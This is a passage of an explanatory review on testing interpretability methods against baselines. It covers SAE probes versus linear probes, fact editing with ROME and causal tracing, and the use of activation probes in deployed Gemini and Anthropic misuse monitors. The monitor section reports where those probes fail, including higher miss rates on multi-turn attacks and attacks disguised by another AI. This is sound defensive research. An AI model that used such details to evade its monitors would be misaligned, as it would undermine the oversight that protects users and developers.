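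The natural baseline for explanations is a capable reader who has only the transcript and the model's visible reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool that describes activations in words had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, the model answered an English prompt in Russian because faulty training data had paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool's explanations may still be right, but these cases are weak evidence that anyone needed the tool to think of them. Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In a blog post on their results, Karvonen and colleagues say that most of the case studies in these reports lack a transcript-only comparison.

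### Side effects and new data

A method that changes a model should improve the target behaviour and leave other behaviour unchanged. The general test in the honesty table is a crude check of this. A better test would also measure abilities close to the target, because a model can avoid lying by refusing to answer or by hedging so much that it makes no claim. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a neuron that supposedly controls the sentiment of a review, where changing the neuron should alter the tone but keep the facts. If the facts change too, the neuron probably has a more general role. For steering, adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would produce.

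The final measurement needs data that wasn't used to develop the method. New questions of the same kind show whether the method has merely memorised its examples. Questions from another source are a harder test, and often a more relevant one, because users won't write their requests in the style of a research dataset. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list common failures in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* and suggest a check for each. They recommend evaluating on random or complete samples and reporting failed cases to prevent cherry-picking. They also recommend using altered inputs and data from a different distribution to catch plausible explanations that fail on other inputs, and running controls with random models or scrambled labels.

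Prompts and settings can overfit, just as weights can. In the account of building *Pando*, the author describes several occasions when prompts and scaffolding seemed to make a tool work on the test examples, but the author had looked only at the favourable parts of the output, or the gain was not statistically significant. Choosing the prompts on one set of examples and freezing them before testing on another prevents the first mistake. Avoiding the second requires enough data. Suppose two methods get 75% and 80% of 200 new questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about four percentage points, so a five-point lead could easily be due to chance.

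### Fair fight, no holds barred, in the wild

Marks distinguishes three grades of demonstration, which differ in what the rivals may do and where the problem comes from. An example from Marks's *Principles* illustrates the differences. A team wants to train a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, but all its X-rays of pneumonia come from hospital A and all the others from hospital B. A classifier can get every training example right by recognising the hospital.

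In a fair test, every method has the same X-rays and the same access to the classifier. An interpretability researcher might find the features that represent the hospital and remove them, while other researchers can try anything else with the same materials. If the interpretability researcher gets the best result, they have probably found something real inside the classifier, since nobody else could do as well with the same resources.

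In a no-holds-barred contest, the rivals may also change the resources, for example by collecting X-rays of healthy patients from hospital A, which would largely remove the problem. Winning this kind of contest is much harder, and shows that the method is the best available solution. Marks expects SHIFT would lose to someone who simply gathered more varied data.

A real-world demonstration deals with a problem that came up in somebody's work, such as a hospital classifier that fails on new patients. This is the best evidence that the problem occurs and that the method can cope with its complications. But a real setting does not make the comparison fair. If the hospital tried only one method, nobody can say whether a simpler one would have worked, and a fair comparison on a small, artificial problem might be better evidence about the method.

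Marks asks interpretability researchers for fair fights and thinks these provide most of the validation. The higher grades also depend on which problems are likely to arise naturally. That is ultimately an empirical question, though Marks thinks people can partly answer it with arguments about future AI systems. Asking for fair fights is reasonable when checking a finding, but someone deciding which method to use should care more about the no-holds-barred result. Marks agrees that outside research, people should probably try to get better data before turning to interpretability.

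The X-ray example also shows which tasks give interpretability a realistic chance. Ordinary machine learning is very good at fixing a model's behaviour when people can easily produce and recognise examples of the behaviour they want, because they can train on those examples. Marks therefore looks for tasks where this is difficult. The right data may be very hard to collect, as when it would mean moving sick patients between hospitals, or people may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad, as when a model writes code with a subtle cheat that reviewers miss. By this rule, the honesty contest is a poor choice for interpretability, because it supplies examples of the desired behaviour, which fine-tuning uses well. It still illustrates what a fair comparison requires.

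### When prompting would have been enough

A white-box tool may appear to help with a task that prompting alone could have solved. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. For example, suppose an investigator uses an SAE to discover that a model approves loans only for applicants over 40. Asking the model directly might have revealed the same rule.

They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let *D* be the transcript of questions and answers that the investigator already has, *V* any explanation obtained from the model, and *X* a new input. The investigator wants to predict *Y*, the model's yes-or-no output on *X*. Let *W* be the output of the white-box tool. Write Acc\* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Every predictor also sees *X*. Then:

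0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The last term, *I*, is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, on average, for someone who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*. Its unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

1. The gain cannot be negative, because a predictor can ignore *W*.
2. Without *W*, the investigator's information gives some probability *p* that the model will output "yes". The best guess is "yes" if *p* is at least one half and "no" otherwise. It is right with probability ½ + |*p* − ½|.
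3. Learning *W* changes the probability from *p* to some *q*. The chance of being right then changes from ½ + |*p* − ½| to ½ + |*q* − ½|, so it cannot rise by more than |*q* − *p*|. The average gain is at most the average size of this shift.
4. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the shift. It is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
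5. The average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of their average. The average divergence is exactly the mutual information, which gives the bound.

If the tool supplies 0.02 nats, the bound is √(½ × 0.02) = √0.01 = 0.1, so the best possible accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points, for example from 75% to 85%. If *W* provides no new information about *Y*, the gain is zero.

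The bound is close to exact in some cases. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely before the investigator sees *W*, and *W* then makes one of them 60% likely. Accuracy rises by 10 points, from 50% to 60%. The mutual information is 0.0201 nats, which allows a gain of 10.03 points. In other cases the tool gives information that doesn't improve accuracy. If "yes" is already 90% likely, and *W* moves it to either 95% or 85% with equal chance, the best guess is still always "yes", so the gain is zero, although the bound allows 8.5 points. At 0.5 nats or more, the bound rules nothing out. It allows a gain of at least 50 points, and accuracy can't rise by more than 50 points because guessing the likelier answer is already right at least half the time.

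The result applies to the best possible predictor, and real investigators do worse. The transcript might contain enough evidence to work out the loan rule, but an investigator could still miss the rule until a tool pointed to the applicant's age. The investigator's accuracy could then rise by more than the bound, even though the tool had added no information. The tool would have really helped, but a more careful reader or a better prompt might have provided the same help, so researchers should try those before crediting the tool.

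Researchers usually can't measure the mutual information for a real model, so the bound is more useful for designing experiments than for calculating results. It implies that they should control the transcript and the explanation while varying the tool. *Pando* does this with models trained to explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all.

### Criteria for an actionable result

A method can beat a baseline in an experiment without producing a result that anyone can act on. Orgad and colleagues rate interpretability work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions with code. Validation is how much evidence shows that the action works. In the honesty example, the claim that models may have an honesty direction would score low on both. A recipe that gives the layer, the vector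 and its strength would be concrete but untested. Results from a comparison like the one in the table would validate it, even if they showed that fine-tuning was better.

According to a companion guide to the paper, most existing work is low on both scales. Such work can still be useful later. For example, the view of MLPs as a memory came with no recommended action, but it led others to develop methods for editing facts. Orgad and colleagues rate some of those methods highly on both scales, along with a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. A high rating applies to the action and doesn't always show that the explanation behind it is right. ROME, for instance, edits facts successfully despite the doubts about causal tracing.

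For work that changes a model's output, one of the paper's further criteria is that the method be more useful than standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers are often "grading on a curve", comparing interpretability methods only with each other. The best of five SAE methods in such a comparison may still work less well than adding a sentence to the prompt.

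Generalisation means that a result holds across random seeds, altered inputs and different models, without researchers having to rediscover it each time. This matters more for some purposes than others. A claim about how language models store facts should hold in more than one model, but a developer repairing a single product may not care whether the same repair works elsewhere.

Specificity requires that changing a component leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, and that the component explains the target behaviour better than the alternatives do. Without the second condition, a researcher might give a special role to one of many components that would have worked equally well. The paper also includes faithfulness as a criterion, though a repair can be useful without it.

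If the explanation is for a person, such as a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, the best measure is whether that person makes better or faster decisions with it. Measuring this usually requires an experiment with human subjects. Orgad and colleagues cite evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance, and they also want explanations to be understandable and stable. A doctor who gets different explanations for nearly identical scans has good reason to ignore the explanations.

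### What a null result can mean

When a method fails to beat its baseline, the finding behind it may be wrong. The finding may also be right, but the tool may be too crude to convey it, the task may not require it, or the person or agent may have used the tool badly. The experiment by Karvonen and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell which explanation is correct.

The agents could use one of three tools: an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about another model's activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of each activation; or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with labelled features. Agents with any of these tools predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents given only the transcript.

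To rule out poor use of the tools, the researchers repeated the test with agents from three model families, rewrote the prompts by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. None of this produced a gain. The agents did use the tools' output. In the random-number case, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a number "between min and max", which helped the agent see that the names were misleading. In other cases the output missed the relevant information or misled the agent, and the good and bad effects cancelled out.

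The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely linked the two as cause and effect. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need to study weights or circuits. Or the information may be there, and better tools could extract it. They also do not rule out that the agents needed better prompting or support, despite the attempts to provide it.

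The task probably also mattered. Similar tools had helped in earlier contests where researchers fine-tuned a model to hide something. In a model trained to keep a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. In the new test, the cause was usually something in the prompt, which an agent without tools could also read. Some edits may also have effects that nobody could predict without running them, so it is unclear how much better the predictions could have been.

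Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas system cards cover more sophisticated behaviour that may be easier to recognise in activations. They still regard the failure as a bad sign for cases that are harder to check. Until the tools do better, they would treat causal claims based on their outputs as suggestive only. This seems fair for claims about why a model did something. The result is less relevant to simpler uses, such as noticing that a model is representing concealment at all.

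Further measurements can narrow down the cause of a failure. Researchers can score the tool's output directly, without a user, as Zhong and colleagues did when they checked whether each tool's scores picked out the parts of the input that determined the decision. Researchers can also give users an explanation known to be correct. If users still predict badly, either they cannot apply explanations of that kind or the task is too hard. If they predict well and the tool's raw scores are no better than chance, the problem is more likely to be the tool or the finding. If users do equally well with no explanation, the task can't show whether the finding is true, because a correct one would not have helped either.

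## Do learned features make better detectors than simple probes?

Detecting harmful requests is one of the easier uses to test fairly, because researchers can label the requests in advance and the obvious baseline is a linear probe, which needs only labelled examples and very little computing time. An SAE takes much more computing to train, so it needs some advantage over a probe to be worth using. Many researchers hoped that it would work better on new kinds of data.

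### Why a few features might carry over better

A dense probe uses every entry of the activation, usually thousands of them. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., Google DeepMind, March 2025) describes three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. The true signal holds everywhere. Spurious correlations hold throughout the original data but not elsewhere, as when the harmful requests all happen to be longer than the harmless ones. Noise consists of quirks of the particular training examples.

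More data reduces the effect of noise but doesn't remove spurious correlations. Testing on held-out examples from the same source won't reveal them, since the same correlations hold there. They show up only in tests on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source or has a different form.

The team expected SAEs to help here. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and an SAE has a feature for each, a classifier limited to a few features should pick those. A dense probe can combine many weak cues, so it can err in more ways.

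### Google DeepMind's test

The team took harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. It added jailbreaks to some harmful requests, such as telling the model to play a character who would comply. It also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only for the text's word count. This gave 4,046 training examples. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless instructions, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. The labels indicated whether the user wanted something harmful, regardless of whether the model refused.

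All the classifiers use activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. The team scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes using five features closed most of the gap, and those using about 20 fit the training set and did nearly perfectly on new examples from the same source. But these sparse probes did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution examples, where the team had expected them to have the advantage.

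The SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe because they had learned from ordinary text and so lacked features specific to conversations. The team therefore fine-tuned them on chats, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chats worked about equally well, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, which let the probes draw on every feature at once. On new examples from the original source, these probes scored only about 0.002 below probes trained on the real activations. Out of distribution, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned ones, so the information the SAEs discarded mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

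Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have missed some of the concepts or learned them badly. An SAE may also have features for the accidental cues that are just as clean as those for the real ones, in which case limiting the number of features would not favour the real ones. This last possibility made the team doubt that even an ideal SAE should outperform simple probes.

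The team said the probing results alone would not have been enough for it to give SAE research a lower priority. It was also responding to other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and to known flaws in SAEs, such as missing features. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, and did not claim to know which of their flaws future versions could fix. The comparison slightly favoured the dense probe, because the team had used SAE features to find and remove faults in the training data before training the probe.

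### A broader test on 113 datasets

A single task might have suited SAEs badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the main ones were repeated on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features. The baselines were five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and a small neural network.

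Their main comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows", measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available:

1. Train all the baselines, choose the one with the best AUC on validation data, and record its AUC on separate test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the options, choose again on the validation data, and record the test AUC of the new choice.
3. Subtract the first test result from the second.

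Choosing probes on validation data matters because, among many SAE probes, a few will do best on the test data by luck. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post on the project, Kantamneni and Engels say that SAEs had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when they picked the best test scores, but the advantage disappeared when they had to choose the method in advance.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit there, so they made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples and varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. On average, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any setting, even though the procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets.

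In another experiment, they flipped up to half of the training labels. This also corrupted the validation data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no advantage. They made the same comparison on eight datasets with altered test prompts, some in another language, and the SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression.

One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. When they tested the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one at all. The feature seems to have responded to something closer to an English phrase than to the general concept its description suggested.

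An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why. Their own probes used only the last token, while Anthropic's used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When they switched to Anthropic's method on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When they added an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent benefit of SAEs had come from using the whole prompt.

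### Why better reconstruction did not bring better probes

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but probes built on them were at most slightly better, and the trend was not statistically significant.

The way researchers measure reconstruction helps explain this. The error is a sum over the whole activation, so directions that vary a lot dominate it. If a concept accounts for 0.5% of the variation in the activations, an SAE could lose the concept completely and still capture 99.5% of the variation, but a probe for that concept would fail on the SAE's reconstructions. A new design could also halve the remaining error without recovering any information a particular probe needs.

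An SAE can also reconstruct activations well using the wrong features, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of the SAE causes this. An SAE has a dictionary of features and an encoder that computes, in a single step, which of them are active. They created data from known concepts and tested classifiers on combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training. They then replaced the encoder with FISTA, a slower algorithm that solves for the best sparse combination of features separately for each activation.

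With the true dictionary, FISTA led to about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With the SAE's dictionary, it was hardly better than the original encoder, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. An older method of learning the dictionary, which also uses FISTA, reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, the older method fell behind the probe because it could no longer learn a good dictionary either.

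These experiments also show how dense probes can fail. Suppose concept A always appears with concept B in training. A probe for A can succeed by partly detecting B, then fail when A appears with C instead. Superposition makes this harder to avoid, because a boundary that is flat in the space of concepts may become curved when the model compresses many concepts into fewer dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million possible concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, while a typical activation has about 4,000.

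So far, the benefit on real models is small. On eight text-classification tasks in Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8% accuracy, the linear probe 95.6% and a standard SAE 94.6%. The test data came from the same sources as the training data, so these results do not show whether the method would do better on data from other sources. No public benchmark in ordinary language yet withholds known combinations of concepts from the training data.

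### Did these experiments really test SAEs?

Marks objected that Google DeepMind's experiment had actually tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing, a classifier using a few of them might not generalise better than a dense probe. On this view, a negative result would count against interpretability for this kind of task rather than against SAEs in particular.

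A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post made a similar argument about their tests. Some tasks may need many basic concepts, and the model may not represent other tasks in a simple form at the chosen layer. Dense probes can make up for this by combining many weak cues, but a probe with 16 features can't. The researchers had used the layer where the baselines did best on average. Someone replying in the discussion agreed that this somewhat favoured the baselines, but doubted that it made much difference.

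Marks was disagreeing with Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, who had argued that a complete and clean set of concepts should have done better. Nanda replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Harmful intent is also something people want to detect, so it counts against SAEs if a simple probe can find it and they can't.

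The objection is convincing for the classifiers that used only a few features. The dense probe's score was also nearly perfect, so an SAE could at best have tied it. But the objection doesn't explain the results on reconstructions, where the probe could use every feature and still lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Those results are direct evidence that the SAEs had left out something relevant.

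Marks thinks a fair test would have people read the feature descriptions and choose which features the classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three of the tasks with altered prompts, using OpenAI's o1 model to rank the features by relevance. Using only the most relevant feature instead of eight raised the AUC on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by altering the prompts. The living-room feature shows why, since it looked entirely relevant and would have passed the selection.

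Another reader suggested that an SAE might find the model's own concept of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the one in the labels. If so, a better test would be whether the feature predicts the model's behavior, such as refusals. Such a feature probably wouldn't be the best filter for a company's safety policy, but it might still help explain the model.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reconcile the conflicting results as Google DeepMind's team does, by arguing that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. This fits most of the probing results, because labelling examples of a concept requires already knowing the concept.

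### A case where SAE probes won

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes an exception, a commercial system that finds personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the developers could train only on artificial messages, so the detectors had to work on real ones in English and Japanese without having seen any in training. The detectors read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model.

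The SAE probes found a larger share of the personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations did, including attention probes, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says the result surprised it and suggests several reasons. The change from artificial to real messages may have been unusually large, the SAE's dictionary was smaller than in most earlier work, and the task was to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Language probably mattered too, since the SAE probes had no advantage in a separate comparison on the training distribution when all the text was in English.

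The result doesn't support the original argument for using only a few features, because the classifier could use the whole dictionary. A smaller language model that the developers fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding each item's exact boundaries and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that probes are still convenient because a company can add new ones at almost no running cost, without retraining a model and risking its existing abilities.

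### Probes in deployed monitors

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have developed monitors that use probes on the raw activations of their most capable models. Probes are attractive mainly because they add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which computes its activations anyway. Having a second language model read every conversation can be very expensive.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team found this task much harder than the earlier test on harmful intent had suggested. Many legitimate security questions look like attacks, and some real prompts are extremely long. Training on long prompts took 22 times the resources, so the team trained most of its probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

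A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, which dilutes a short harmful request inside a long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens each score 5 and 900,000 others score zero, the average is below 0.001. Taking the highest score avoids this, but with so many tokens, a few harmless ones are likely to score highly by chance. The team chose a design that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest of those. The table compares it with other detectors.

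| Detector | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns | Missed attacks, AI-written disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Windowed attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

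The windowed probe largely solved the problem of length, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the probe was still about twice as likely as Flash to miss attacks that developed over several turns or that another AI had disguised as part of a story.

False alarms matter a great deal because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million short prompts are attacks. At its error rates on short prompts, the windowed probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct. The team therefore combined the probe with a language model in a cascade, which accepts the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high and sends the other prompts to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and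 colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that guards against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The probe and the model work better together than either does alone, apparently because they pick up different signs of harm. The full system needs about an eighth of the computing power of an earlier cascade without probes. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while the first version of Anthropic's classifiers had refused 0.38%.

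By Marks's definition these probes are baselines, so their success shows the value of access to activations more than the value of explaining them.

Probes still have practical drawbacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists accuracy among the problems that keep them from wider use, because defensive and offensive security work are often hard to tell apart. Even a probe that needs little compute can slow a model down if it checks every token through separate software, so continuous monitoring is practical only when developers build the probe into the program that runs the model.

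## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell you where to edit it?

Editing a fact means changing a model without disturbing its other answers, whereas a probe only reads the model's activations. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing, changes the weights where tracing suggests the model stores a fact, and it edits facts well. But when researchers later checked individual facts, they found that edits worked just as well at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

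### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME treats an MLP as a memory. The neurons' activity is the key, which identifies the subject, and the MLP's second weight matrix, *W*, turns it into a value. To change the model's output for the Space Needle's location to Paris, ROME changes *W* so that the Space Needle's key produces a new value.

1. To find the key *k*, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the neurons' activity at the name's last token.
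2. To find the value *v*, it searches for an MLP output that makes "Paris" the likely answer. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
3. It then changes *W* so that *k* produces exactly *v*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

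new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ, where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k* / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Here *C* summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Since *u*ᵀ*k* = 1, the new matrix maps *k* to *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*. For any other key *k*′, the output changes by *u*ᵀ*k*′ times (*v* − *Wk*). If *u*ᵀ*k*′ were 0.05 for the Eiffel Tower, its value would move a twentieth as far. Dividing by *C* gives less weight to directions that many keys share, which keeps *u*ᵀ*k*′ small for most subjects. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

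Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives results for 7,500 of these statements in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the new answer became more likely than the old one. The third shows how often the old answer stayed more likely for similar subjects, for which it is still correct.

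| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model often gave the new answer for similar subjects too. Limiting the weight changes fixed much of that but made the edit fail on most paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems, but its edits work in only one direction. After an edit changes where the model places the Space Needle, the model still names it as the landmark of Seattle, and changing that takes a second edit.

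Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. To check this choice, they ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, consistent with the traces, and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, near the average trace's peak at layer 15. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

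### Comparing traces and edits one fact at a time

The two averages could agree even if tracing a particular fact didn't help find where to edit it. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing with editing fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already recalled correctly. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and ROME normally edits layer 6, a choice also based on average traces. For many of the facts, though, the trace peaked well away from layer 6, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

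One of the facts was that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, which the edit changed to Sweden. The researchers scored each edit in three ways, using the probability *p* of the new answer:

- The rewrite score is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved on the original prompt, or (*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before). An edit that raised "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97 / 0.98, or 0.99.
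- The paraphrase score is the same calculation for reworded prompts, which also began with some unrelated text.
- The neighbourhood score measures how little the edit affected similar subjects, such as another place in Spain. It is 1 − |*p* after − *p* before| / (½ + |*p* before − ½|), so 1 means no change and 0 means the largest possible change.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to rewrite there, with a correlation of −0.13 between the tracing effect and the rewrite score. They should have been easier to rewrite if tracing showed where to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

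Hase and colleagues then pooled the results from different layers and measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% on its own, and the tracing effect explained 1.6% on its own. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer already explained.

Nearly every edit succeeded on the rewrite score, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at the other layers except the last, so much of the 94.7% of variation explained by the layer probably reflects ROME's failure at layer 28. The paraphrase score is a better test in this respect, because the layer explained only 27.9% of its variation, but tracing still added just 2.4 points. For the neighbourhood score, tracing added 0.5 points, and neither factor explained much.

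The researchers also tested whether most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit would hit part of them. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. They got similar results with a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and a different localisation method that sets activations to zero.

### Changing the edit to resemble the trace

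Causal tracing restores a true answer after noise has hidden the subject, whereas ROME inserts a false answer while leaving the subject intact. To test whether this mismatch was to blame, Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems that each resemble tracing more closely in some way. They tried each problem with four methods: ROME, MEMIT (a successor that spreads the change over several layers), and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column of the table gives the largest increase in explained variation in rewrite scores that tracing provided with any of the four methods.

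| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make a false answer likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer even more likely | 1.1 points |
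| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer although noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

Causal tracing helped predict where to edit only for fact forcing, and only with fine-tuning. Fact forcing matches causal tracing most closely because it has the same input and goal, but this also gives it little practical use. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early or middle layer would work better than following the trace. It is more surprising that tracing didn't help with erasure, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help someone delete it.

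Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. For example, a strong enough signal for "Sweden" at layer 6 could outweigh evidence for "Spain" that the model adds at layers 16–20. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers around usually damages it badly, so later layers should depend on getting the right information at the right point.

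The traces can be accurate despite these results, because a trace shows where activations carry information about a fact, not where changing the weights would have the best effect. Averaged over many facts, tracing did help to identify a region and a token position where ROME works well, but it could not improve on that default for individual facts. The experiments covered simple facts in two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

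### Does a successful edit prove the location?

Many researchers have reasoned in the opposite direction. They edit a component that seems to represent something and take the expected change in behaviour as evidence that they found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using a case where it looked convincing.

The case studied was inference-time intervention, which makes a model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads. The model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 heads. The method trains a linear probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds to each head's output a multiple of the difference between its average activations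 for true and false answers.

Wang and Veitch first compared these 16 heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, editing them all in the same way. They scored the model's answers for both truthfulness and informativeness. Editing the probed heads worked much better (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

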